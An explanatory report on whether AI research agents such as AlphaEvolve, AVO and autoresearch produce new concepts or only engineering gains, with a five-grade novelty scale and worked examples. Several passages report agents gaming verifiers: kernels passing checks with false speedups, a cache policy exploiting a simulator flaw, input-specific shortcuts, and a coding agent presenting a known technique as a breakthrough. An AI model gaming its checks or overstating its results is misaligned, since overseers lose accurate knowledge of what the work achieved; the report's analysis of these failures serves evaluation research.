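# Whether AI research agents produce new concepts or only engineering gains

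## What counts as a new idea in AI research

A research agent is a language model that proposes changes to a program, writes and runs the code to test them, and decides what to try next. AI companies and university groups now use these agents to work on the software that trains AI models, develop training recipes, design new models, and produce whole research papers. An agent's change can raise a score without containing an idea that nobody had before. People disagree about whether such improvements contain new ideas, partly because they mean different things by "new". Choosing a definition requires some knowledge of what can be invented in AI research.

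### How a language model works and learns

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The operations use millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey for policymakers, explains that training algorithms adjust the weights when the model makes mistakes, and that the layers come to represent patterns in the data, with more abstract patterns in deeper layers.

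The architecture is the design of this computation: which operations, in which order. Most leading models are transformers, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced at Google. Its central operation is attention. For every token the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of other tokens, converts the results into shares that add up to one, and averages the values in those proportions. In symbols:

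Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of a key, and the softmax function produces the shares. A token can draw directly on another token thousands of words earlier. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, and a good deal of later work on architectures, including the linear attention family, aims to reduce that growth.

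Training happens in stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a set of fully open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes three. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token. The largest K2 model did this over 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific text. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on more carefully chosen data and longer documents. Post-training then improves particular skills, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a verifier (an automatic check) scores the outcome, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

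Verifiable rewards are training scores from a program that checks the model's answer, such as a solution to a mathematics problem or a piece of code. In the older alternative, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second model trained to imitate people's preferences. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose developers chose verifiable rewards to keep the noise of such a second model out of the training signal.

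The optimizer is the rule that turns mistakes into changes of the weights. In its simplest form:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The gradient measures how fast the error would rise if the weight increased slightly, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. Adam, the optimizer that Vaswani and colleagues used, also keeps running averages of past gradients for each weight. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose rather than one the model learns in training. Other hyperparameters include the number of layers and the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates. Many hyperparameters follow a schedule. For example, Vaswani and colleagues raised the learning rate steadily for the first 4,000 steps and then lowered it in proportion to the inverse square root of the step number. The objective, data, optimizer and stages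 make up a training regime.

Kernels, one level below all this, are low-level programs that each carry out one operation on an AI chip. A kernel loads numbers from memory, computes, and writes the result back. Two kernels can compute the same thing, yet one can run several times faster than the other.

### The loop that research agents share

Nearly all the systems in this field run the same loop, though their machinery differs. An agent proposes a change and runs it, a verifier scores the result, and the system keeps the better version as the starting point for the next proposal. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) describes this loop in AIDE, an agent for machine-learning tasks. AIDE writes a first program from the task instructions, trains a model with it, and uses the results to write the next program. It stores its attempts as a tree so it can return to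 a promising branch. *EurekAgent* (2026) surveys another group of systems, in which the language model mutates existing programs and the system uses their scores to choose which to keep.

People have usually decided a great deal before the loop starts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well models design experiments, includes a sample task in which the agent must pick 500 million tokens of training text from about five billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The aim is for a small model trained on that text to predict good text in all nine. Jaffe and Sherburn fixed the goal, the metric (average prediction error on held-out text), the architecture, the training script and the budget of 40 GPU-hours. The agent may choose the documents, their order and a few hyperparameters. In the sample exchange, the first experiment gives each language an equal share with no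 filtering, as a baseline for later selections.

Some tasks leave the architecture or the optimizer open, but people nearly always supply the goal, the metric and the starting code. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that most recent work on autonomous AI research has an agent try to improve a fixed, narrow metric.

The verifier in such a loop registers only a higher score. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) points out that a high score doesn't show whether an agent found a new idea or combined established techniques. It doesn't even guarantee that the agent did the task. An agent can also score well by training its model on the data the verifier uses for scoring. This report calls results that raise the score through a flaw in the verifier "evaluation exploits". To judge how new a result is, someone has to examine what changed.

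### Five grades of novelty

No standard scale for this exists. The following one is this report's own. Each grade has an example that people made, without agents.

1. Tuning: a known setting gets a different value. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, trained four language models at Meta. They gave the two smaller ones a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and the two larger ones half that.

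2. The same computation done faster. FlashAttention, a kernel from Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, returns exactly the result of ordinary attention. Ordinary kernels write the full table of comparisons between tokens to the chip's large, slow memory and then read it back. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks that fit into the small, fast memory next to the processor, and recomputes some intermediate numbers when it needs them again. In one measurement this took more arithmetic (75 billion operations against 67 billion) but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

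3. Recombination of known techniques. The LLaMA architecture is a transformer with three modifications, and Touvron and colleagues name an earlier model as the inspiration for each: a way of normalizing the inputs of each sub-layer (GPT-3), an activation function (PaLM) and a method of encoding word order (GPT-Neo).

4. A new mechanism within a known family. The optimizer Muon came out of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Muon takes the update for a whole matrix of weights and, through a short series of matrix multiplications, brings its different directions to roughly equal size before applying it. According to Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, this cut the training time in the contest from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. The model remained a transformer and training still went by gradient steps, but the step itself was of a new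 kind.

5. A new family of architectures or training regimes. The transformer is the obvious case. Most earlier translation systems used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one position at a time, so that each step must wait for the one before. Vaswani and colleagues dropped recurrence altogether. Their model could process all positions of a training sentence in parallel, and it beat the best earlier English-to-German results by more than two points on the usual translation score.

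Grades 4 and 5 together are what "conceptual novelty" means from here on.

The borders between grades are open to dispute. Attention existed before 2017, mostly as an addition to recurrent networks, and the transformer's residual connections and layer normalization also came from earlier papers, so a strict grader could call the transformer a recombination. That seems too strict, because removing recurrence changed what kind of model it was, but this is a judgment. FlashAttention is a similar case at a lower grade. Its inventors describe the two techniques inside it as well established, and they added the principle that an attention algorithm should put reducing memory traffic ahead of reducing arithmetic. The "mixture-of-value attention" in one of the *K2-Horizon* models is also disputable. Mixture-of-experts is a known technique in which only a few of many parallel sub-networks run for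 each token, and the K2 team applied it to the part of attention that computes the values, with 64 experts of which four are active. Grade 4 looks right, since attention now computes something different, but someone else could see an old technique in a new place and give it a 3.

Jaffe and Sherburn use a different scale, which sorts submissions into four classes. A "tuned" submission follows an existing recipe, a "composed" one combines published components essentially unchanged, a "modified" one changes the structure of at least one component, and an "invented" one has a component with no counterpart in the literature. The scale has no separate class for faster kernels, and it does not distinguish a new part from a new family.

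*When AI Designs AI* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far an agent's method is from human ones instead of sorting methods into verbal classes. For each task, the paper breaks the published human methods into modules, records the choices people have made for each module, and counts the modules in which the agent's method differs from the nearest human one. It classifies a method that does not fit the modules at all as out of the space. Hyperparameters do not count, so pure tuning has a distance of zero. The main strength of this approach is that anyone can trace a difference to a particular module. But distance is not the same as invention, because a method can differ from every human method in three modules and still consist entirely of choices that people had already made.

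### Four tests for a claimed discovery

A grade describes only the kind of change someone claims to have made. Checking whether the claim holds up takes four separate tests.

A new idea must be absent from prior work. Language models are trained on much of the research literature, and they are poor judges of what is new in their own output. *Automating ML for Science*, a 2026 paper on coding agents, reports that Claude Code repeatedly presented the cosine learning-rate schedule, an established technique, as a creative breakthrough.

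That schedule lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve and had been standard practice for years; the LLaMA models used it. Checking whether an idea is new therefore requires a literature search, but wording is a poor guide. The grading instructions in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) warn that a text can closely resemble earlier ones and still contain a new mechanism, while a vague idea may resemble nothing and contain none. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) scores distance from the literature separately from non-obviousness, a useful distinction because an idea may be missing from the literature only because it was too obvious to write down. A search can also miss earlier work, so finding no match doesn't prove that an idea is new.

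A gain that appears alongside a new idea may have another cause. An agent may introduce a new mechanism and change the learning rate in the same experiment, and the learning rate may account for the whole gain. The gain may also be due to chance, because two training runs that differ only in their random starting numbers end with slightly different scores. Researchers usually check for both with an ablation, in which they remove the new part, leave everything else unchanged, and repeat the run several times. The strongest human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's study measured the spread in scores between identical runs in their first experiment, and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that spread.

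A trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. The research loop needs experiments that use little compute, which means small models and short runs, while the models that matter commercially are thousands of times larger. For this reason, *K2-Horizon* chose its mix of training data by the scores predicted for full-sized models, not by the scores measured in small trials. Muon's gain did carry over to larger models. Cunningham and Shetty list Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, among those that use it.

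One test of a new idea is whether other people adopt it. People who build on an idea risk their own time and computing budget, so their choice is evidence beyond the paper's own results. Muon, for example, is now one of the standard optimizers in PyTorch, the most common software library for training models. But adoption takes time and companies keep much of what they use secret, so a lack of known adopters is very weak evidence against a result that is only a few months old.

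None of the four measures how valuable a result is. By 2022 researchers had proposed many approximate forms of attention, some of them quite original, that needed far less arithmetic than exact attention. As Dao and colleagues point out, many of these ran no faster in practice, and they did not gain wide adoption. FlashAttention, which computes exact attention, did speed up training. The LLaMA models mostly combine existing techniques with a great deal of data, and the version with 13 billion weights outperformed GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on most benchmarks. A well-chosen learning rate can be more valuable than a new mechanism. Some benchmarks therefore score novelty separately. *InnoGym* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates it from performance gain, and *AlphaIdeaBench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the novelty of a research proposal from its soundness and feasibility.

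### The two positions

On one view, agents only optimize within the existing paradigm of transformers, pre-training on text, and reinforcement learning afterwards. Cunningham and Shetty, of the evaluation group METR, compare agents to a robot in an orchard that picks every apple up to a certain height and none above it, though a better robot will reach higher. They quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that his own agents' improvements were "not novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)". Kirgis and colleagues attribute the limit to the optimization loop itself, because improving a fixed metric does not teach an agent to choose hypotheses, to decide what evidence would settle a question, or to see that an approach has failed and start over.

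The other view is that agents have begun to produce new ideas. Its defenders can point out that human inventions, including the transformer, also consist largely of known parts, so an agent's use of familiar components is weak evidence against originality. *Beyond Final Scores* says an approach can count as novel without a new technical primitive if it uses familiar components in a way that the standard approaches to the task do not suggest. Someone who accepts that definition will find more originality in the same results than someone who requires a new mechanism. The disagreement is therefore partly about how to define novelty and partly about what the agents have produced.

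## AlphaEvolve and agents that write faster code

Faster code is among the easiest results to verify. A timer shows whether a program has sped up, and comparing its output with the old program's shows whether it is still correct. Agents had some of their first practical successes in this area. People have had real ideas for speeding up programs without changing their output, so unchanged output isn't enough reason for a sceptic to dismiss the agents' successes as only good engineering. To tell whether agents have had such ideas, we have to look at what they changed.

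### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs through a kind of artificial evolution in which language models write the mutations. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes each step.

The user starts with a seed program and an evaluation function. The seed has to run, but it can solve the problem badly, and some seeds consist of one-line functions that return a constant. The evaluation function runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. The user adds comments to the seed to mark where a changeable region begins and ends. Code outside the markers stays fixed, so the system can, for example, rewrite a model's layers without changing the scoring code.

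In each round, the system picks one program to improve and a few others as inspiration from a database of earlier programs, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. In one illustrative example, the task is to train a small image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier program with 79.6% accuracy, the current one with 86.2%, and a request for a new idea. The language model answers with a short explanation and a list of edits, each pairing a passage of the current code with its replacement. The edits raise the number of network blocks from three to six and swap the Adam optimizer for AdamW, a well-known variant that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

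AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the evaluation function on the new program. If evaluation takes a lot of compute, it runs in stages, and only programs that do well on small tests go on to larger ones. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 compute-hours to evaluate a single candidate.

Finally, AlphaEvolve stores the program and its scores in a database. A database that kept only the top scorers would soon fill with near-copies of one program, so AlphaEvolve borrows from two older evolutionary methods. MAP-Elites keeps the best program in each of many niches (short programs and long ones, for example), and island models let several populations develop separately.

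In 2025, AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many quick proposals and the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce fewer, better ones. It can evolve hundreds of lines of code with thousands of proposals, whereas FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system of this type, needed millions to evolve a single function of 10 to 20 lines. In ablations on two mathematical tasks, results got worse when the team gave the model only the seed program every time, and also when it left background on the problem out of the prompt. On one of the tasks, the team also tested a single small model in place of the pair, and results again got worse.

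### What Google has used it for

The best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up much of a language model's arithmetic. A kernel for it cuts large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory and the compiler. AlphaEvolve evolved a better rule for choosing the size than the one Google's engineers had written. The new rule was scored on half of a collection of real matrix shapes and then tested on the other half. It made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main language model, by 1%. This is grade 1, tuning, on the scale of novelty, because the code the agent wrote picks values for a setting that engineers were already adjusting.

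AlphaEvolve also optimized a version of the FlashAttention kernel for a transformer that Google serves on GPUs. It edited the compiler-generated intermediate code, which people rarely modify. The kernel ran 32% faster (up to 32.5% in Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025)), and the code around it ran 15% faster. AlphaEvolve checked its code on random inputs during the search, and human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for every possible input.

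A third result decides where computing jobs run in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job even if its processors are idle, and that idle capacity is stranded. AlphaEvolve found this formula for ranking machines:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the same for memory. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c equals m. A job that would take half of each scores −3, while one that would take 80% of the processors and 20% of the memory scores −5.25, although c + m is 1 in both cases. The rule therefore favours machines on which processors and memory run out together. Google tested it in a simulator, then on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then deployed it across all its data centres. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing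 resources.

In the fourth result, AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit for Google's AI chips, and the designers accepted the change. This is less impressive than it sounds because, as Novikov and colleagues note, software used later in the design process found the same improvement independently.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report on the system's first year, describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of these chips. It quotes Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the silicon. The report doesn't describe the circuit, so outside readers can't tell whether it contains a new idea. The report also lists a 20% cut in the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage, and a cut of nearly 9% in the storage footprint of software through compiler strategies.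 The payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers and improve the model's quality. In December 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview for Google's cloud customers, and general release followed in July 2026.

These results do well on two of the four tests for a discovery but are weak on novelty. Google measured the gains in production, at full scale, and kept the changes. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, called the infrastructure gains impressive in his generally critical review, *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), but added that Google had published too little for an outsider to evaluate them in depth.

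### How much a faster kernel can save

A 23% speedup of a kernel and a 1% saving in training time may look inconsistent. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs 1/1.23 = 81.3% of its old time, a saving of 18.7%. If the kernel took a share f of the whole training time, then

f × 0.187 = 0.01, so f ≈ 0.053

The kernel accounted for about 5% of Gemini's training time. The same reasoning gives a general limit. Set the old run time to 1, and suppose that a search makes a share f of it s times as fast and leaves the rest alone. The new run time is (1 − f) + f/s, and

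overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − f). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With f at 5.3%, the limit is 1.056, so even a kernel that took no time would have made Gemini's training only 5.6% faster.

Faster kernels can speed up other workloads more. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) found that five operations took about 64% of the GPU time in traces from a production system. The table gives the overall speedup for that share of running time, for the share taken by Gemini's kernel, and for a hypothetical 90%.

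| Share of run time the search can touch | That share runs 1.23 times as fast | That share runs twice as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| 64% | 1.14 | 1.47 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 1.20 | 1.82 | 10 |

Klarna's doubling of training speed means, by the same formula, that AlphaEvolve could affect at least half of the original training time, since speeding up a smaller share could not double the overall speed.

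Successive small savings multiply, and an agent can raise f by moving on to other parts of the code. But the ceiling still separates kernel work from the higher grades of novelty. A faster kernel saves time only where it runs, while a new architecture or training regime can change how much computation the whole run needs.

### Kernel agents and their verifiers

AlphaEvolve is a general system, but many others only write kernels. A kernel agent receives a reference program, usually in PyTorch, and writes a replacement in a lower-level language such as CUDA, which NVIDIA provides for its chips. The verifier compiles the replacement, compares its output with the reference on a sample of inputs, and times it. The agent reads the errors and timings and tries again.

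*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test for this in February 2025, with 250 tasks in three levels. The first level has single operations such as a matrix multiplication, the second has several operations to merge into one kernel, and the third has whole neural networks (*STARK*, 2025). The test's measure, fast_p, is the percentage of kernels that are correct and more than p times as fast as the baseline, so fast_1 counts every correct kernel that beats the baseline.

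The same month, the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that turned PyTorch code into CUDA kernels and evolved them. The reported speedups were very large, but some of the largest turned out to come from exploiting flaws in the evaluation. *LARK* (2026) describes kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with false speedups of 50 to 120 times. It also cites later work by Sakana researchers in which leaving out the affected tasks lowered the reported overall speedup from 3.13x to 1.49x, removing about three quarters of the apparent gain.

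The choice of baseline can mislead as much as a weak check. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) added hidden tests and timed the kernels of seven leading models against PyTorch with TF32, a faster number format that the chip supports and a competent user would switch on. The overall speedup of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower overall than PyTorch's. The models also often wrote shortcuts that worked only for particular input values. However, each model wrote its kernels without feedback from earlier attempts, and that feedback is an agent's main advantage.

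A third problem is that a model can pass without writing much of a kernel. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* tested models on writing kernels in FlyDSL, a language for AMD's chips. Qwen3.7-Max got 84.8% of its answers right, but only 43.8% of its code counted as FlyDSL, because it often called PyTorch's existing routines. An agent built to prevent this wrote real kernels, which outperformed the hand-tuned production code on both attention operations.

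Mathematical proof would be a stronger check than testing on sampled inputs, and *LARK* is one of a few projects that attempt it. The method is still limited. ProofWright, an earlier verifier, can prove that a kernel uses memory and threads safely, but its proofs that a kernel computes the same thing as the reference cover only simple operations that treat each number separately.

### The strongest kernel results of 2026

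*AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) set a harder baseline than PyTorch: the best existing code for attention, one of the most heavily optimized operations in AI. The two best versions for NVIDIA's B200 chip were the one in NVIDIA's cuDNN library and FlashAttention-4, the latest open descendant of FlashAttention. Engineers had spent months on each. The team at NVIDIA gave the task of writing a faster version to a general-purpose coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, along with chip manuals, programming guides and the source code of FlashAttention-4.

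AlphaEvolve uses a fixed procedure to choose which earlier programs the model sees, while the agent in AVO chooses what to read, when to test and when to go back to an older version. A kernel with wrong output scores zero. If the agent stalls or keeps repeating itself, a supervising process steps in and suggests other directions. The agent ran for seven days without human help, tried more than 500 directions and saved 40 successive versions.

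For causal attention, in which each token can use only itself and earlier tokens, the final kernel was 0.4% to 3.5% faster than cuDNN and 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. Without that restriction, it was 1.8% to 2.4% faster than cuDNN on long texts and about equal on short ones. These measurements used the same text lengths and batch sizes as the search. The gains extended to a broader comparison of 80 combinations, most of them not used in the search, where the kernel averaged 10% faster than cuDNN and 3% faster than FlashAttention-4. It was slower than cuDNN in 12 of the 80 and slower than FlashAttention-4 in six.

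Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, also let the agent run its own search and query a database of every earlier idea and attempt. With $10 of model use per task, their agent wrote a kernel for one operation that ran in 2,080 microseconds, compared with 2,198 for the best published rival in the comparison. They too found flaws in verifiers that other groups had been using. Their own system's score on a signal-processing task fell from 0.926 to 0.795 after they repaired the verifier.

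Anthropic has tested each of its models by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

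The ceiling formula implies that a 52-fold speedup is possible only if the agent can affect at least 1 − 1/52 = 98% of the run time, and the starting code must have wasted nearly all of that time. Code for a company's large training runs doesn't waste that much, and Anthropic warns in a footnote against reading the figure as a speedup of real training runs for the same reason. The comparison between models on identical code is informative and shows very large progress within a year. The comparison with people is rougher because the human figure covers only a few hours of work.

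In a similar case, Farahbakhsh and colleagues tested their agent on a kernel puzzle for a simulated processor, which Anthropic once used as a take-home test for job applicants. The agent's code ran 154 times as fast as the naive version but needed only 12.6% fewer steps than the best rival agent's code. Large speedups mostly reflect how slow the starting code was.

### Same output, new idea?

FlashAttention shows that work can be original even if it preserves the output. It is a grade 2 invention, but it rested on an idea about what makes attention slow. Understanding how the kernel gets around an apparent obstacle helps in judging whether agents have had a comparable idea.

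The softmax function in attention weights each value v by e^s, where s is its comparison score, and divides by the sum of these exponentials. Exponentials of large numbers overflow, so kernels first subtract the largest score from all the others. That seems to require having every score at hand before the averaging can begin. FlashAttention, which sees only one block at a time, gets by with three running quantities: the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials (ℓ), and the weighted sum of the values (o). When a block contains a larger score m′, the kernel corrects the old totals before adding the new terms:

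ℓ ← ℓ × e^(m − m′)
o ← o × e^(m − m′)

After the last block, o/ℓ is the exact answer.

The largest gain that Chen and colleagues analyse in AVO concerns this correction step. Up to version 19, the agent's kernel checked in every block whether the maximum had changed, and skipped the correction if it hadn't. The check saved arithmetic but forced groups of threads to wait for one another. In version 20, the kernel always computes the correction factor and uses 1 when no correction is needed. This made it safe to use a faster way of ordering memory operations, and the two changes together raised average speed by 8.1% for unrestricted attention and 1.6% for causal attention.

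Chen and colleagues describe two other changes. One lets the threads that normalize the output start on the first half of the work while the chip is still multiplying matrices for the second half. This gained 1.1% for unrestricted attention and 0.4% for causal attention. The other moved some registers, the chip's fastest storage, from threads that had spare ones to threads that needed more. FlashAttention-4 gives its three groups of threads 192, 80 and 48 registers each, and the agent changed these to 184, 88 and 56. This gained 2.1% for unrestricted attention, with no measurable gain for causal attention.

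Chen and colleagues regard these changes as evidence of real reasoning about hardware, because each required thinking about several parts of the chip at once. That seems right, but it doesn't make the changes new. Replacing a conditional step with an unconditional one, overlapping two stages of work and rebalancing registers are all standard techniques of GPU programming, and the third is plain tuning. Like FlashAttention, version 20 accepts extra arithmetic to avoid a longer delay. But FlashAttention came with a general principle about memory traffic that other engineers could apply to their own kernels, while the agent's version is a local fix to a step that exists only because of the human idea.

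Two further results bear on whether agents have had such an idea. The agent needed only 30 minutes to adapt its kernel to grouped-query attention, a variant in which several queries share keys and values, and it again beat both human versions. This is evidence that the kernel is sound, though grouped-query attention is closely related to the original operation. The more interesting result is a kernel for GatedDeltaNet, a linear attention architecture, which ran up to 4.1 times as fast as the standard library. This kernel could contain a new idea, but nobody has shown one, and Chen and colleagues report its running times without saying what the agent changed. Part of the gap may come from the programming language, since the library uses Triton, which is higher-level than the CUDA used for AVO's attention kernels.

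So the sceptic's argument fails as a general rule, but its conclusion holds for the kernels whose workings Google and NVIDIA have published. None contains an idea comparable to FlashAttention's. Their techniques may come from existing text and code. Chen and colleagues tested their system on two other kernels with and without manuals and example code. The full system's kernels were only 2.4% and 12.5% faster, so the language model had probably already learned most of what it needed from existing sources.

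### The matrix algorithm and the mathematical records

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, though it needs more additions. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 matrix of blocks and applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers. Strassen's method is useful because it can be applied repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, as Novikov and colleagues acknowledge, but they can't be applied this way. There is also a 47-multiplication method that can be applied to blocks, but only in arithmetic with the two numbers 0 and 1.

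AlphaEvolve found the 48 products by improving a program that searches for multiplication methods. Each such method corresponds to a way of breaking up a certain three-dimensional table of numbers into simple parts, and the number of parts equals the number of multiplications. AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that searches for such a breakdown by gradient steps, as in training a neural network. Over 15 mutations, it changed the program's optimizer and added random noise and a penalty that pushes the numbers towards whole and half values so that the result is exact. For 14 matrix sizes, the improved programs found methods that need fewer multiplications than the best previously known methods.

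The search program and the method it found deserve separate grades. Novikov and colleagues credit the program with several original ideas, but most of its visible ingredients (AdamW, gradient noise, penalties that grow during the run) are familiar from machine learning, so grade 3 fits. The method is grade 2 because it gives the same product with fewer multiplications. It was absent from prior work, and anyone can check it exactly. Its underlying idea, trading multiplications for additions in a way that works on blocks, is Strassen's, although one could argue for grade 4 because the new method uses complex numbers and Strassen's does not. AlphaEvolve found a better instance of that idea, much as AVO found a better way to carry out FlashAttention's correction step.

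Davis doubts that the method has much practical or theoretical value. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so the count for two matrices of real numbers is between 50 and 144. In principle, applying the method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices helps, because each level saves one multiplication in 49. In the worst case, where every multiplication is complex, it would take 54 levels to offset the threefold increase in multiplications, and the matrices would need more than 10³² rows. For very large matrices, the work grows with the 2.79th power of their size, compared with an exponent of 2.81 for Strassen's method. Theorists already know methods with an exponent of about 2.37, though those are useless in practice.

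Google also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, most of which involve finding an object with some extreme property. It matched the best known answer in about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. Here too it evolved search programs, each of which had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. One record concerns the kissing number, the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. The proven upper limit is 868. Davis, a self-described non-mathematician, finds the two papers behind the earlier record more interesting because their methods, a study of symmetry and an extension of an optimization method, might lead to other results.

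Davis also asked for information that Google had left out: the problems where AlphaEvolve failed to improve on known results, the number of attempts, and the human time behind each success. Google DeepMind had written that most of the mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a later study of people using the system, reports that experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the scoring that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. The two accounts may describe different problems. But if the scoring took months to get right, some of the insight in the result belongs to the people who wrote the scoring.

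### ArchAgent's cache policies

In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design cache replacement policies, a task that explicitly calls for new mechanisms. A cache is a small, fast memory close to a processor. When it is full, a replacement policy decides which block of data to throw out. The simplest common policy, LRU, throws out the block that has gone unused for longest. Mockingjay, the best human-designed policy on the usual benchmark, predicts when the processor will next need each block and throws out the one whose next use is furthest away. These policies are for ordinary processors, but the question of what counts as a new mechanism is the same for AI models.

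ArchAgent started from Mockingjay's code and scored each new policy in a simulator. An early policy seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3% to 4%, but it was exploiting a flaw in the simulator. It skipped certain writes to the cache, and the simulator dropped those writes instead of doing the work of sending them to main memory. After the team dealt with this, an 18-day run produced a policy that was 0.9% faster than Mockingjay with prefetching (loading data before the processor requests it) and 0.7% faster without.

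The 0.9% policy adds four mechanisms to Mockingjay. It counts how often the processor uses each block and protects the frequently used ones. It admits less new data when the cache is missing a lot. It penalizes instructions that tend to load unused data, and it evicts blocks that would be easy to prefetch again. In an ablation, the first two together accounted for 0.8%, and the others helped only in combination. Gupta and colleagues present the mechanisms as new, but their own survey of earlier work includes predictors of unused blocks and policies that take prefetching into account, so grade 3 looks right. In a separate run, they let the system tune only 13 numerical settings, separately for each program, which gained another 1.5%, more than the four mechanisms had.

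ArchAgent's larger success came on traces from Google's data centres, where Mockingjay does worse than LRU. In two days the system discarded Mockingjay's main components and arrived at a policy close to SHiP, an older human design. The new policy was 8.2% faster than LRU, compared with 2.9% for SHiP. Unlike SHiP, it labels its predictions so that different instructions don't overwrite each other's records. It also learns every time the processor looks for a block, whereas SHiP learns only when the block leaves the cache. This second change alters how the policy learns and is the strongest candidate for grade 4 among the results here. The case for it is still weak, because Gupta and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately, so nobody knows how much of the gain comes from the new way of learning, and all the measurements come from a simulator.

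## Agents that improve training methods

An agent that works on training methods can produce larger gains than one that writes kernels, and it has more room for original ideas. The largest gain would come from a new training regime. None of the language-model agents below has found one, but most had little chance to, because the people who set the tasks had already fixed the objective and usually the data.

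### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a research agent reduced to three files. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, describes the files. The first prepares the data and never changes. The second holds the model, optimizer and training loop in about 630 lines, all of which the agent may edit. The third contains plain-text instructions from the person in charge.

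Each autoresearch trial trains a small model for about five minutes, and the agent keeps its edit only if it lowers the validation loss, which is the model's prediction error on text kept out of training. Unlike AlphaEvolve, autoresearch works on a single version of the program.

Karpathy's best-known result came from a private version of the system, which worked on nanochat, his code for training a small language model cheaply. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. These experiments used a 12-layer model. Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer model and timed how long eight H100 chips took to train it until it outscored GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of 22 tests. He records in nanochat's *Leaderboard* that the time fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

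The gain is probably not luck. Seven identical runs of the previous version scored between 0.251 and 0.268, some above and some below GPT-2's 0.2565, while five runs of the agent's version averaged 0.269. Most of the saving came from training on less text. The two launch commands differed only in the ratio of training tokens to weights, which Karpathy lowered from 9.5 to 8.7. If the number of weights stayed the same, that is 8.4% less text, and faster processing accounts for the remaining saving of about 3%.

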